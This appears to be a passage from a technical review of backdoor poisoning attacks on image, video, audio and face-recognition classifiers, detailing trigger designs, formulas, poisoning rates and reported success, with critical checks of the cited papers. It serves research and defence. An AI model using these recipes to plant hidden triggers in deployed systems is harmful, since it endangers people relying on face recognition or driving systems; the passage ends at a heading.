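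Earlier attackers chose a trigger arbitrarily and then had to make the network associate it with the target class. Zeng and colleagues instead compute a trigger that already points towards that class. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker trains a substitute network on the public images, then trains it briefly on the target-class examples.
2. They search for one faint pattern δ that, when added to the target-class images, makes the substitute as confident as possible in the target class. Formally, δ minimises the sum of L(f(x + δ), t) over those images, with no pixel changing by more than 16 levels out of 255.
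3. They add δ to a few target-class images and leave the labels alone.
4. Once the victim's network is in use, they add δ at three times the strength to any image they want misclassified.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with older attacks at very low poisoning rates.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Narcissus | Turner and colleagues' method | Patch, wrong labels | Blended, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
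| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | 97.4% | 3.2% | 88.1% | 78.0% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 of 12,454 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0% | 30.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 of 100,000 | 85.8% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The 25 CIFAR-10 images are 0.5% of the target class, and the 50 Tiny-ImageNet images are 10% of that dataset's target class. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 to 300 images on CIFAR-10, so their method's failure with 25 doesn't contradict their results. The older clean-label attacks exceeded 90% success on CIFAR-10 only when 70% of the target class was poisoned, and accuracy on clean images of that class then dropped from 94% to about 85%. Narcissus also worked when the substitute and the victim's network had different architectures, with success rates between 82% and 100%.

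The poisoning may not account for all of this success, since a trigger optimised against one network may also work on a clean one. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 network, but the same figure appears in a second comparison with a different trigger. It is also close to the rate expected from ordinary mistakes, because a network that misclassifies 4.4% of images, spread evenly over nine wrong classes, would put about 0.5% in each. The 0.44% was therefore probably measured on images without any trigger, in which case it doesn't show how a clean network responds to the Narcissus trigger.

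*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that is easier to interpret because it calculates the trigger from a fixed formula, without any data or substitute network. Such a pattern can't contain much information about birds or faces, so most of its effect presumably comes from the poisoning. With a change of at most 10 levels out of 255, 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images gave a success rate of 95.7%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the attack's success rate was over 83% with 0.4% of the whole set poisoned, which is 40% of the target class if the classes are equal in size.

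### Stripes and reflections

Other researchers concentrated on the trigger itself. Barni and colleagues added a smooth signal v to images of the target class and left the labels unchanged. For handwritten digits, which have a dark background, they used a ramp:

v(i, j) = jΔ/m

where i is the row, j the column, m the number of columns and Δ the strength. With Δ = 30, the background brightens from black on the left to a very dark grey on the right. On traffic signs a ramp would get lost in the detail, so they used a sine wave:

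v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

With Δ = 20 and f = 6, the trigger puts six faint vertical stripes across the image. Barni and colleagues call it almost invisible.

The attack required poisoning a large share of the target class. With 40% of a digit's images poisoned, the ramp's success rate was 69% to 91%, depending on the digit, and 86% to 99% when its strength was doubled at test time. With 20% poisoned, the success rate for the digit 4 was as low as 23%. On traffic signs, with 20% of the class poisoned, success rates ranged from 26% to 73% with the weakest test signal and from 78% to 93% with the strongest. These traffic-sign figures are averages over only the seven of 15 classes that were easiest to fool, so the average over all classes must be lower.

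Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, used a trigger that occurs naturally, the reflection that appears when someone takes a photograph through glass. Their attack, Refool, adds a second photograph x_R to the image:

x' = x + x_R ⊗ k

The symbol ⊗ is convolution, and the small grid k determines the kind of reflection. If the reflected scene is in focus, k is a single number between 0.05 and 0.4, and the reflection is faint but sharp. If the scene is out of focus, k is a blurring filter. If the glass is thick, k produces a ghost image, with two copies of the reflection a few pixels apart.

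Some photographs work better as reflection triggers than others, so Liu and colleagues selected theirs by experiment from 5,000 public photographs. They poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with 200 of them, trained a network, and counted how many test images the network assigned to the target class when each reflection was added. They repeated this with the highest-scoring photographs and reused the final set on all the other datasets. An attacker therefore doesn't need the victim's data to choose the reflections. The trigger can also be any picture from the set rather than one fixed pattern, which makes it harder to filter out.

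Refool is a poison-only, clean-label attack. With 20% of the target class poisoned, it succeeded 91.7% of the time on German traffic signs (3.2% of the whole training set poisoned), 81.3% on faces (0.6%) and between 75% and 82% on 12 ImageNet classes (3.3%). Liu and colleagues report 24% success for BadNets on the German signs, far below what other researchers found, but they seem to have run it without changing the labels. The comparison therefore shows the difficulty of clean-label poisoning more than any weakness of patch triggers.

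### Warping and image-specific patterns

Stripes and reflections add something to the picture. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, move the existing pixels instead, on the theory that people are bad at noticing small geometric distortions and networks are good at it. The new image is

x'(p) = x(p + M(p))

so the pixel at position p takes its colour from a slightly different place, given by the warping field M. To make M, the attacker draws random arrows on a coarse 4 × 4 grid, scales them so that the typical shift is a fraction of a pixel, and interpolates smoothly between them. They use the same M for every image. The viewer sees a normal picture in which a round sign may not be quite round.

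Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who controls the training. 10% of the training images get the warp M and the target label, and another 20% get a randomly disturbed version of M and keep their true label. This "noise mode" forces the network to respond to the exact warp. Without it, the backdoor worked just as well, but the network had learned pixel-level side effects of the warping, which an existing detector found. An attacker who controlled only the data could probably imitate the noise mode, but would have to alter 30% of the training set. The attack's success rate was between 98.8% and 99.9% on four datasets.

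Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, give each image its own trigger, using a technique for hiding messages in pictures. They train two networks together. An encoder takes an image and a short text, such as the name of the target class, and returns an almost identical image. A decoder learns to recover the text from that image. The attacker then discards the decoder, runs 10% of the training images through the encoder and changes their labels to the target class. The added noise depends on the image, so no two poisoned images share a pattern, but all of them contain the same text in a form that a network can detect. In the notation used for other triggers, T(x) = G(x, text), where G is the encoder.

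The attack is poison-only and dirty-label. It succeeded 99.5% of the time on 200 ImageNet classes and 100% of the time on 100 faces. With 2% of the training set poisoned, it succeeded over 95% of the time on both. To check that each trigger was specific to one image, Li and colleagues added the noise made for one image to another. Success fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on faces, so the face triggers were interchangeable in practice, perhaps because aligned faces are so similar.

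The table below compares the main attacks. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) sorts the stripes, the image-specific noise and the warping into the same threat models.

| Attack | What a viewer sees in the training image | Labels | Attacker controls | Dataset and share poisoned | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine stripes | Faint vertical stripes | Correct | Data | 16 traffic signs, 20% of class | 26–93%, best seven classes |
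| Perturbed image with corner pattern | Slight distortion and a bold or faint corner mark | Correct | Data | CIFAR-10, 1.5% of class | Over 50% for half the classes, bold mark |
| Hidden trigger | Slight noise, no trigger | Correct | Data, and knows the pretrained layers | ImageNet pairs, 100 images added to 800 | About 56% |
| Reflection | A faint second scene | Correct | Data | German traffic signs, 20% of class | 91.7% |
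| Image-specific noise | Slight noise | Wrong | Data | 200 ImageNet classes, 10% of whole set | 99.5% |
| Warping | Slightly bent outlines | Wrong | Training | CIFAR-10, 10% of whole set, plus 20% as noise | 99.6% |
| Narcissus | Faint noise | Correct | Data | CIFAR-10, 0.5% of class | 97.4% |

### Are the triggers invisible?

Nguyen and Tran provide the best evidence on several of these triggers, having run the same test on five of them. They explained each attack to 40 people, then showed them 25 genuine traffic signs mixed with 25 triggered versions and asked which were which. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine ones, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They mistook 8.7% of the signs with patches, 2.7% with sine stripes, 2.3% with reflections and 1.4% with blended patterns. So people who knew what to look for caught about 97% of the stripes and reflections,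 which their inventors had described as nearly invisible or natural. Warping was Nguyen and Tran's own method, which may have biased the test, but the gap is too large for bias to explain much of it.

Warping did better, but people still caught the trigger 61% of the time, so the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is too strong. The trigger may be hidden well enough in practice, because the participants also called 17.4% of the genuine signs fake. At those rates, an inspector checking 10,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, would flag 61 poisoned images and over 1,700 clean ones.

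The warped images and Li and colleagues' image-specific ones still have wrong labels, which an inspector can spot more easily than the triggers. Of the attacks in the table, only the hidden trigger and Narcissus combine correct labels with a trigger that is either absent from the training images or limited to faint noise.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) presents an attack on people who enlarge their training sets with AI-generated images. Twenty participants who knew about backdoor triggers tried to pick the poisoned image from groups of five and did no better than chance.

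Many papers use image-quality scores instead of human judges to measure how visible a trigger is, and these scores can mislead. A common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the average squared change per pixel value and a higher score means a smaller change. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues' triggers score 27 and a blended white square scores 46, yet they say the square is quite obvious, especially on a dark background. The square scores high because it covers only 0.8% of the image, so the average change over all the pixels is small.

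A trigger that people can't see may still be easy to find inside the network. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) compares image-quality scores with a measure of how well a backdoor blends into the model, and finds that the two measures disagree.

Most of these claims also apply only to the training images. Barni and colleagues, Turner and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues all got better results by strengthening the trigger at test time, as Chen and colleagues had with their blended patterns. A stronger trigger may go unnoticed in an automated system, but not where a person also sees the image.

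### Did the success rates hold up?

These attacks often did much worse when other researchers repeated them. Abad and colleagues tried warping and image-specific noise on pretrained networks with small amounts of poison. At the highest poisoning rate they tested, the noise had a success rate of 90% and the warping 59%. With 0.5% of the set poisoned, the rates were 50% and 12%. The way they count success, 12% on a ten-class dataset would be close to no effect. The original papers used 10% poisoning for their main results, and Nguyen and Tran controlled the training, so these results don't refute them, but they suggest that an attacker with access to only a little of the data is better off with a visible square.

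*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) recommends that papers always report an attack's success and stealth together, because a faint trigger that rarely works is not a successful stealthy attack. By that standard, warping fails when 0.5% of the data is poisoned.

Results for the clean-label attacks vary even more. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested a defence against the sine stripes and a clean-label attack it abbreviates as CL, the usual label for Turner and colleagues' method. With 10% of the target class poisoned, the stripes succeeded 48.2% of the time and CL only 1.8%, so the researchers poisoned 50% of the class to make the attacks strong enough to test the defence. Liu and colleagues had got 73% for the stripes and 78% for Turner and colleagues' method on German traffic signs with 20% poisoned. Success evidently depends a lot on details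 such as the strength of the trigger at test time and how the victim flips and crops the images, so a single success rate is weak evidence of how one of these attacks would do against a different victim.

Faint triggers also have to survive any changes made to an image before it reaches the network. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023), which promotes a visible alternative, found that compression and noise can make almost all invisible triggers ineffective. There is at least one counterexample: Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the backdoor still worked on 96% of the photographs. A warp changes the shapes in the picture, which a camera mostly preserves, while compression is designed to discard detail like faint noise.

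## From 2020: video recognition

A video classifier sorts short clips into classes such as "biking" or "applying eye makeup". In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) tried to plant a backdoor in a video classifier using Turner and colleagues' method for images, which slightly perturbs correctly labelled training examples and adds a patch to them. The method succeeded 78.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 images but only 1.1% on UCF-101, a standard collection of action clips. Their own attack reached 82.2%. Three years later, another group got close to 100% with ordinary image triggers, but also changed the labels.

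### How a convolutional network classifies a clip

The simplest approach to video recognition is to run an image network on each frame and average the results. As Carreira and Zisserman (2017) point out in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, this ignores the order of the frames, so the network may be unable to tell someone opening a door from someone closing it.

One way to account for the order of frames is to add a long short-term memory network (LSTM) on top of the image network. The image network turns each frame into a list of features. The LSTM processes these lists in order, updates its memory after each one, and predicts the class after the last frame.

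A 3D convolutional network slides its filters through time as well as across the frame. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter covers a 3 × 3 square of pixels in three consecutive frames, so it can respond to an edge that moves to the right and ignore one that stays still. The extra dimension adds many weights, and the action datasets of the time were too small to train them well. Carreira and Zisserman trained a 3D network with eight convolutional layers from scratch, and it classified only 51.6% of UCF-101 clips correctly.

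I3D (for "inflated 3D") is built from a trained image network by copying each N × N filter N times along the time axis and dividing the weights by N. If a video is one picture repeated, the inflated filter gives the same response as the original filter gives to the picture, so I3D starts with what the image network has learned about still images. It can then learn about motion from Kinetics, a set of 240,000 training clips of 400 actions, before being fine-tuned on a smaller dataset.

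Many video classifiers also use optical flow, which a separate program computes and which records how far each pixel appears to move horizontally and vertically between frames. A two-stream classifier runs one network on the colour frames and another on the flow, then averages their predictions. I3D can in principle detect motion from colour frames alone, but adding flow raised its accuracy on UCF-101 from 84.5% to 93.4% without pretraining on Kinetics.

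UCF-101 is a much harder target for a clean-label attacker than CIFAR-10. It has 101 classes with about 100 training clips each, compared with 5,000 training images per class in CIFAR-10. At the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels, a frame has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and a clip has dozens of frames.

### A trigger computed for the target class

Zhao and colleagues blame four conditions for the failure of the image method: the extra time dimension, the high resolution, the large number of classes with few examples in each, and the correct labels. Their attack has three stages:

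1. The attacker trains a clean video classifier F on the same dataset.
2. They use F to compute a patch that makes videos of other actions look like the target class.
3. They perturb some target-class videos, add the patch to every frame and leave the labels alone.

In the second stage, the attacker looks for the trigger t that minimises

Σ L(F((1 − m) · x + m · t), target class)

over videos x from other classes, where m marks the patch's position. The search takes 2,000 steps. In each one, the attacker adds the current patch to ten random videos, calculates how the loss changes with each pixel value in the patch, and moves every value by one brightness level in the direction that lowers the loss. The finished patch looks like coloured noise and differs from frame to frame. Zeng and colleagues later built Narcissus on a similar idea.

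The third stage adds perturbations to make the victim's network rely on the patch, changing pixels by at most 16 levels out of 255. A "targeted" perturbation raises F's loss on the correct class, as in Turner and colleagues' method, and often makes F confident that the video shows some other action. A "uniform" perturbation pushes F towards giving every class the same probability, so that the video no longer resembles any one action.

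Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on I3D with a 20 × 20 patch. They poisoned 30% of the target class, which is 30 videos or 0.3% of the training data. Across ten target classes in UCF-101, the attack succeeded 70.2% to 91.3% of the time, while Turner and colleagues' method never exceeded 3.8%. Accuracy on clean videos did not noticeably fall.

They then tried each kind of patch with each kind of perturbation, on UCF-101 and on HMDB-51, a dataset of about 7,000 clips in 51 classes. The success rates were as follows.

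| Patch | Perturbation | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed | Targeted | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Fixed | Uniform | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random, new in each frame | None | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Random, new in each frame | Targeted | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Random, new in each frame | Uniform | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Optimised | None | 61.1% | 69.2% |
| Optimised | Targeted | 82.2% | 81.0% |
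| Optimised | Uniform | 76.9% | 81.7% |

Most of the success came from optimising the patch. The perturbations raised the optimised patch's success rate by 12 to 21 percentage points but did not make the other two patches effective. Changing the pattern from frame to frame was also ineffective by itself.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on still photographs with 224 × 224 pixels, 20 classes and about 400 images per class, and their attack again did better than Turner and colleagues' method. High resolution and few images per class evidently cause some of the difficulty even without motion, so the time dimension may not be the main obstacle.

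Two of the percentages in Zhao and colleagues' paper are wrong. They write that a 16 × 16 patch, which succeeded 61.2% of the time, covers 0.005% of the image, but it covers 256 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.5%. The 28 × 28 patch, which succeeded 93.7% of the time, covers 1.6%. They also report 68.1% success with 0.001% of the dataset poisoned, but if 30 videos are 0.3% of the data, 0.001% is a tenth of a video. They probably put a percent sign after a fraction in both places. The second figure would then mean about ten videos, or 10% of the target class. That is still a small number, but the result is hard to reconcile with their statement that success drops sharply when less than 20% of the class is poisoned.

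The attack's success rate also dropped when Zhao and colleagues poisoned too much of the target class. It was above 60% with between 20% and 70% of the class poisoned, and almost zero with all of it poisoned. Turner and colleagues had found the opposite on images, where a network trained on a fully poisoned class relied entirely on the trigger. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the network needs some clean examples to learn the target action's features, which the patch imitates, and that without them it learns some other feature more obvious than the patch. The perturbation could be that feature, though they did not test this. If every video in the class has been perturbed, the noise identifies the class perfectly, and the attacker doesn't add it to test videos.

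The attack was weaker against networks that use optical flow. Zhao and colleagues added the patch to the colour frames and computed the flow from the result, as a victim's software would. With 70% of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 68.5% of the time on the colour network, 15.2% on the flow network and 54.7% on the two combined. They had optimised the patch's colours for the colour network, and the flow network receives only the apparent motion produced by the patch's flicker. Randomly sampling and cropping the frames during training also weakened the attack, lowering its success on the colour network from 82.2% to 56.3% when the usual 30% of the target class was poisoned.

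### Would the trigger work without poisoning?

Zhao and colleagues compute the patch to fool a clean classifier, so it might fool the victim's network even if the attacker had not poisoned the training data. This is more likely in their experiments because the attacker and the victim both train I3D networks from the same Kinetics weights on the same dataset.

Zhao and colleagues report no control test, in their text or tables, of the patch on a network trained on clean data. One of their graphs has an axis for the amount of poisoning that starts at zero, but they do not state the success rate at that point.

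Other results show that poisoning made some difference. The perturbations appear only in the training videos, so apart from any random variation between runs, the 21 points that the targeted perturbation added on UCF-101 must have come from training. The collapse with a fully poisoned class also shows that the patch does not fool every network trained on these videos. But the 61.1% without perturbations could be largely an adversarial effect.

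On still images, optimised triggers can work on networks that have not been poisoned. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) reports success rates of up to 45.7% before poisoning and up to 99.0% after it. In *Silent Killer* (2023), another clean-label attack on images, the success rate of an optimised patch was on average 46 points higher than that of an ordinary coloured patch. Such a gain could come from a stronger backdoor, a stronger adversarial example or both, so the researchers also plotted the optimised patch's success without poisoning.

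Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, ran the control for a clean-label attack on recordings from event cameras. These cameras do not take frames. Each pixel reports separately when its brightness rises or falls, so a recording is a list of events, each with a position, a time and a direction of change. The victims are spiking networks, one convolutional and one a transformer for each dataset. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time and fires when the total passes a threshold. Before it fires, the total at step τ is

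H(τ) = βV(τ − 1) + X(τ)

where X is the new input, V is what was left after the previous step, and β is the fraction that the neuron retains. Ten events in a quick burst can therefore make a neuron fire when the same ten events spread over a longer period would not.

The attack by Riaño and colleagues changes only the times of the events. They divide each recording into 16 time steps and try three triggers. The first squeezes all the events into a single step, the second moves them into the first four steps, and the third shifts the whole recording by eight steps, wrapping the end round to the beginning. The number of events at each pixel stays the same, so a picture made by adding up the whole recording is identical with and without the trigger.

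They ran the control on a convolutional network that classifies event-camera recordings of handwritten digits, and poisoned 10% of the target class for the comparison.

| Trigger | Clean network gives target class | Poisoned network gives target class |
|---|---|---|
| Events squeezed into one step | 0.0% | 100% |
| Events moved to the start | 0.5% | 69% |
| Recording shifted | 1.2% | 22% |

Almost all of the success here came from poisoning. But these triggers follow fixed formulas rather than being optimised against a network, so there was little reason to expect them to produce the target class on a clean one. We can't tell from the control how Zhao and colleagues' patch would have done on a clean network.

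The study shows that a clean-label attack on recordings of motion can work without an optimised trigger. On the digits, 59 poisoned recordings (1% of the target class and about 0.1% of the whole set) gave 100% attack success. On CIFAR10-DVS, which contains event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 pictures, nine poisoned recordings gave 84% and 45 gave 100%. On a hand-gesture dataset with only 97 recordings in the target class, four poisoned recordings had no effect and 48 gave 84%. Squeezing a recording into one step also destroys its natural timing, which may help the trigger in the same way as Turner and colleagues' perturbations.

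Some of these backdoors would be easy to notice because they lowered accuracy on clean data. The transformer's accuracy fell from 93% to about 70% on gestures, and the convolutional network's fell from 62% to about 54% on CIFAR10-DVS. The timing of the trigger also mattered in ways that are hard to predict. On the gestures, a burst at the beginning or end of the recording succeeded about 80% of the time, but one in the middle succeeded only 18% of the time.

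### Ordinary image triggers with wrong labels

In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) returned to dirty-label attacks. Their attacker trains the network for the victim, as in BadNets, and poisons 10% of the whole training set. They took five triggers from work on images: a patch, a blended pattern, sine stripes, warping, and a small change to two frequency components of each frame.

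With the same trigger in every frame, all five attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on I3D with UCF-101. The lowest success rate across three datasets was 86.7%, for the blended pattern on HMDB-51. Accuracy on clean videos was at most 1.5 points below that of a clean network. The attacks were about as successful on SlowFast and on TSM, an architecture that uses 2D filters.

Hammoud and colleagues also varied the trigger from frame to frame, for example by moving the patch or changing the frequency of the stripes. They write that this almost always improved both the attack's success rate and clean accuracy. Their tables support this for the success rate, which rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, including from 86.7% to 96.0% for the blended pattern on HMDB-51. But clean accuracy fell in eight comparisons and rose in only five.

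A video attacker also has to consider which frames reach the network. Classifiers usually sample a few dozen frames and crop them, so they may skip a frame that contains the trigger or cut off a trigger in a corner. Hammoud and colleagues trained networks on clips with 1, 8, 16, 32 or a random number of poisoned frames out of 32, and tested each network with different numbers of triggered frames. Training with one poisoned frame gave the most reliable backdoor. Because the network had learned from the hardest case, a single triggered frame, it still responded when sampling removed most of the triggered frames.

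### How much of the difference comes from the labels?

Hammoud and colleagues present their results as contradicting Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that image attacks work poorly on video. The results are compatible, though, because Zhao and colleagues listed correct labels among the conditions that make the attacks fail.

Both groups fine-tuned an I3D network, pretrained on Kinetics, on UCF-101 and put a fixed patch in every frame of the poisoned videos. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when the poisoned videos had wrong labels, and about 1% of the time or less when they had correct ones. The architecture and dataset were the same, so they can't explain the difference. The number of poisoned videos might explain it, since 10% of the training set is about 1,000 clips, while Zhao and colleagues poisoned 30.

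Using clean labels also limits how much data an attacker can poison, because the attacker can only alter videos of the target class, which make up about 1% of UCF-101. Even poisoning all of them, which would leave no clean examples of the class, would mean poisoning only a tenth as many videos as Hammoud and colleagues did.

Wrong labels can make a backdoor attack more effective, but they do not guarantee success when little of the training data is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues' patch worked far better with wrong labels than with correct ones, even when the clean-label attack used many times more poisoned images. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used wrong labels and a much fainter trigger than a patch. With 1% of UCF-101 poisoned, its attack succeeded about 80% of the time on one of four networks,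 but the other three had difficulty learning the backdoor.

Hammoud and colleagues' attacker also had the advantage of controlling the training, and could add the trigger after the software had sampled and cropped the clip. The trigger therefore always reached the network intact, whereas random sampling and cropping had weakened Zhao and colleagues' attack by 26 points.

The labels probably explain most of the difference, both directly and by limiting how many videos the attacker can poison. To measure how much they explain, someone would have to put the same patch in the same number of videos, once with correct labels and once with wrong ones, which neither group did.

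### Glitches and sounds as triggers

Hammoud and colleagues also used three common video faults as triggers: motion blur, compression errors and a lag of two or three frames. All three succeeded at least 97.2% of the time on every dataset, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points. Someone who noticed the trigger would probably blame the camera or the connection. But these faults also occur by accident, so a shaky camera could activate the backdoor when no attacker is present, and the victim might then investigate the errors.

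Some video classifiers also use sound. Hammoud and colleagues trained an audio network on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of actions that people can recognise by ear. The network reads a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. One trigger was a quiet 800 Hz tone, and the other was noise between 5 and 6 kHz. Both succeeded about 96% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49.2% to about 47%. Hammoud and colleagues call the triggers inaudible, mainly because the spectrograms show no clear traces of them. A listening test would be stronger evidence, since people hear well at both triggers' frequencies.

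They then combined the audio and video networks in two ways. In late fusion, each network scores the classes separately, and the system adds up the scores. In early fusion, a single classifier receives the features from both networks.

| What the attacker poisoned | Success with late fusion | Success with early fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 63–75% | 98.2–99.8% |
| Audio only | 71–78% | 92–94% |
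| Both | 99–100% | 99.8–100% |

With late fusion, the clean network's scores can outweigh the backdoored network's, whereas with early fusion the final classifier can learn to rely on the trigger's features from either network. Hammoud and colleagues therefore suggest a partial defence for a victim who pays someone else to train the expensive video network. The victim could train the audio network themselves and use late fusion, although the attack would still succeed at least 63% of the time.

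### A trigger spread over time

Li and colleagues object that putting an image trigger in each frame ignores what distinguishes video from images. Defences built for images can examine the frames one at a time, and many of the triggers are visible. Li and colleagues instead designed a trigger that exists only in the clip as a whole.

Their method uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. For a clip, the waves extend across the width, the height and the duration, and each has a coefficient that gives its strength. The attacker does the following:

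1. Calculate the coefficients for the whole clip.
2. Add the same large number, δ = 50,000, to a fixed set of them.
3. Convert the coefficients back into a video, and clip any pixel values that fall outside the range from 0 to 255.

In the notation of the paper, with clip v, waves b_n, coefficients r_n and chosen set I, the triggered clip before clipping is

v' = Σ r_n b_n + δ · Σ b_n, with the second sum only over n in I

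The trigger is the second sum. Each wave runs through the entire clip, so the change is distributed over every frame. Li and colleagues alter 625 spatial coefficients at each of ten time frequencies, 6,250 in total. Although δ looks enormous, a 32-frame clip has about 1.6 million values per colour channel, and the typical change to a pixel is only about 2 brightness levels. (The paper numbers the time frequencies 35 to 44, but a 32-frame clip has only 32 of them, numbered 0 to 31, so its description of the trigger is incomplete or contains an error.)

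The attack is dirty-label and poisons 20% of the training set. Li and colleagues tested it on four 3D convolutional networks and three datasets, the third of Greek sign language. The table's accuracy columns compare a clean network with the backdoored one.

| Network | UCF-101 accuracy | UCF-101 success | HMDB-51 accuracy | HMDB-51 success | Sign language accuracy | Sign language success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
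| SlowFast | 84.5 → 81.0% | 97.9% | 60.6 → 59.8% | 97.6% | 95.3 → 89.6% | 99.9% |
| Res(2+1)D | 77.4 → 69.9% | 99.4% | 53.6 → 53.0% | 99.6% | 95.6 → 91.1% | 100% |
| S3D | 90.6 → 90.3% | 96.9% | 69.3 → 67.5% | 90.4% | 95.4 → 93.8% | 100% |
| I3D | 89.0 → 87.5% | 97.3% | 66.6 → 59.0% | 85.0% | 94.2 → 92.2% | 99.5% |

The high success rates came with a high poisoning rate, and accuracy fell by more than 5 points in three of the 12 cases. With 5% of UCF-101 poisoned, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on SlowFast and Res(2+1)D. The trigger also worked after a change of frame rate. When Li and colleagues added it to 32-frame clips and then kept only 16 of the frames, it succeeded 96.4% of the time on S3D.

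Spreading the trigger over time did not make it more effective than ordinary image triggers. On SlowFast with UCF-101, the new trigger succeeded 97.9% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the patch, 99.4% for the blended pattern and 99.9% for the sine stripes. The frequency trigger that Hammoud and colleagues had also used was less visible by both image-quality measures. Any advantage of the new trigger is in how well it evades defences.

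The backdoor also responded to time frequencies other than those used in training. When Li and colleagues altered lower frequencies at test time, the backdoor still activated in all four networks. Its success rate fell as the frequencies rose, quickly for SlowFast and much less for Res(2+1)D. They call this unintended activation "collateral damage" and suspect that it comes from the clipping step, which slightly alters coefficients the attacker did not choose. The network may then learn to associate those changes with the target class too. WaNet's warping had a similar problem before Nguyen and Tran added their noise mode.

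More recent attacks target models that predict or generate video. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a model that predicts the next few seconds of road video for a self-driving car. In the poisoned training clips, the attacker inserts a delivery rider in yellow into the first frames but not the later ones. The model learns to predict a clear road when such a rider appears, and the car's path planner relies on that prediction. *BadAction* (2026) attacks a video generator that responds to a user's controls. Its trigger can be a particular sequence of control inputs, after which the picture freezes and stops responding to the user.

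## From 2021: real objects as triggers, and object detection

Most of the triggers described so far are edits to an image or video file, so the network receives them almost exactly as the attacker made them. A real object looks different in every picture because its apparent size, shape and colour vary with distance, angle and light, and the camera may blur or compress it. The 2017 papers tested a sticker on one stop sign and glasses on five people, which was too little to show whether an attacker could rely on an everyday object.

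### Worn objects and face recognition

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test. They used one phone to photograph ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. This gave them 535 clean photographs and 2,670 with a trigger.

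The attack is poison-only and dirty-label. The attacker adds photographs of people wearing the trigger, all labelled as one target person. The victim retrains the last two layers of an existing face recognition network. The results below are for 25% of the whole training set poisoned.

| Trigger | Success, VGG16 | Success, ResNet50 | Success, DenseNet | Clean accuracy, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
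| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 92% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% | 94% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% | 63% |

These rates include photographs of the target person, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%. Wenger and colleagues report over 90% success for everything except the earrings, but the white tape also fell short of that on DenseNet. Their claim that the effect on clean accuracy was negligible is true of the sunglasses, but the stickers and tattoos lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points on two of the three networks.

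When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, success on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%, while moving objects off the face lowered success to 72% for the bandana and 81% for the sunglasses. Size does not explain the earrings' failure, since the tattoos are about the same size. Maps of the image regions behind each decision showed that the network relied on the middle of the face, even with an earring in the picture. Wenger and colleagues conclude that a trigger for face recognition has to be on the face. However, their victim network kept most of its layers from earlier training on faces, so a network trained from scratch might learn to use an earring more easily.

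They also tested a weaker attacker, who supplies photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset and picks a target from the other 65. A quarter of the attacker's photographs contained the trigger. The sunglasses, bandana and tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the stickers fell to 85% and the tape to 68%.

An attacker may not need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger. Wenger and colleagues pasted sunglasses and bandanas into clean training photographs, and the real objects then activated the backdoor about as well as pasted ones. In 2017, Chen and colleagues needed some photographs of people wearing the glasses to plant their backdoor, but they poisoned a far smaller share of the data.

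The backdoors also worked well on poor-quality camera images. When Wenger and colleagues blurred or compressed the test photographs, or added noise to them, the sunglasses and bandana triggers often still worked even after clean accuracy had visibly dropped. For some smaller triggers, the attack's success rate fell roughly as clean accuracy did.

One weakness of the study is that the network had probably seen most of the test subjects wearing the same object during training, because the researchers chose the poisoned photographs at random and tested on the rest. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the person being tested out of the poisoned images.

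### Triggers that a dataset already contains

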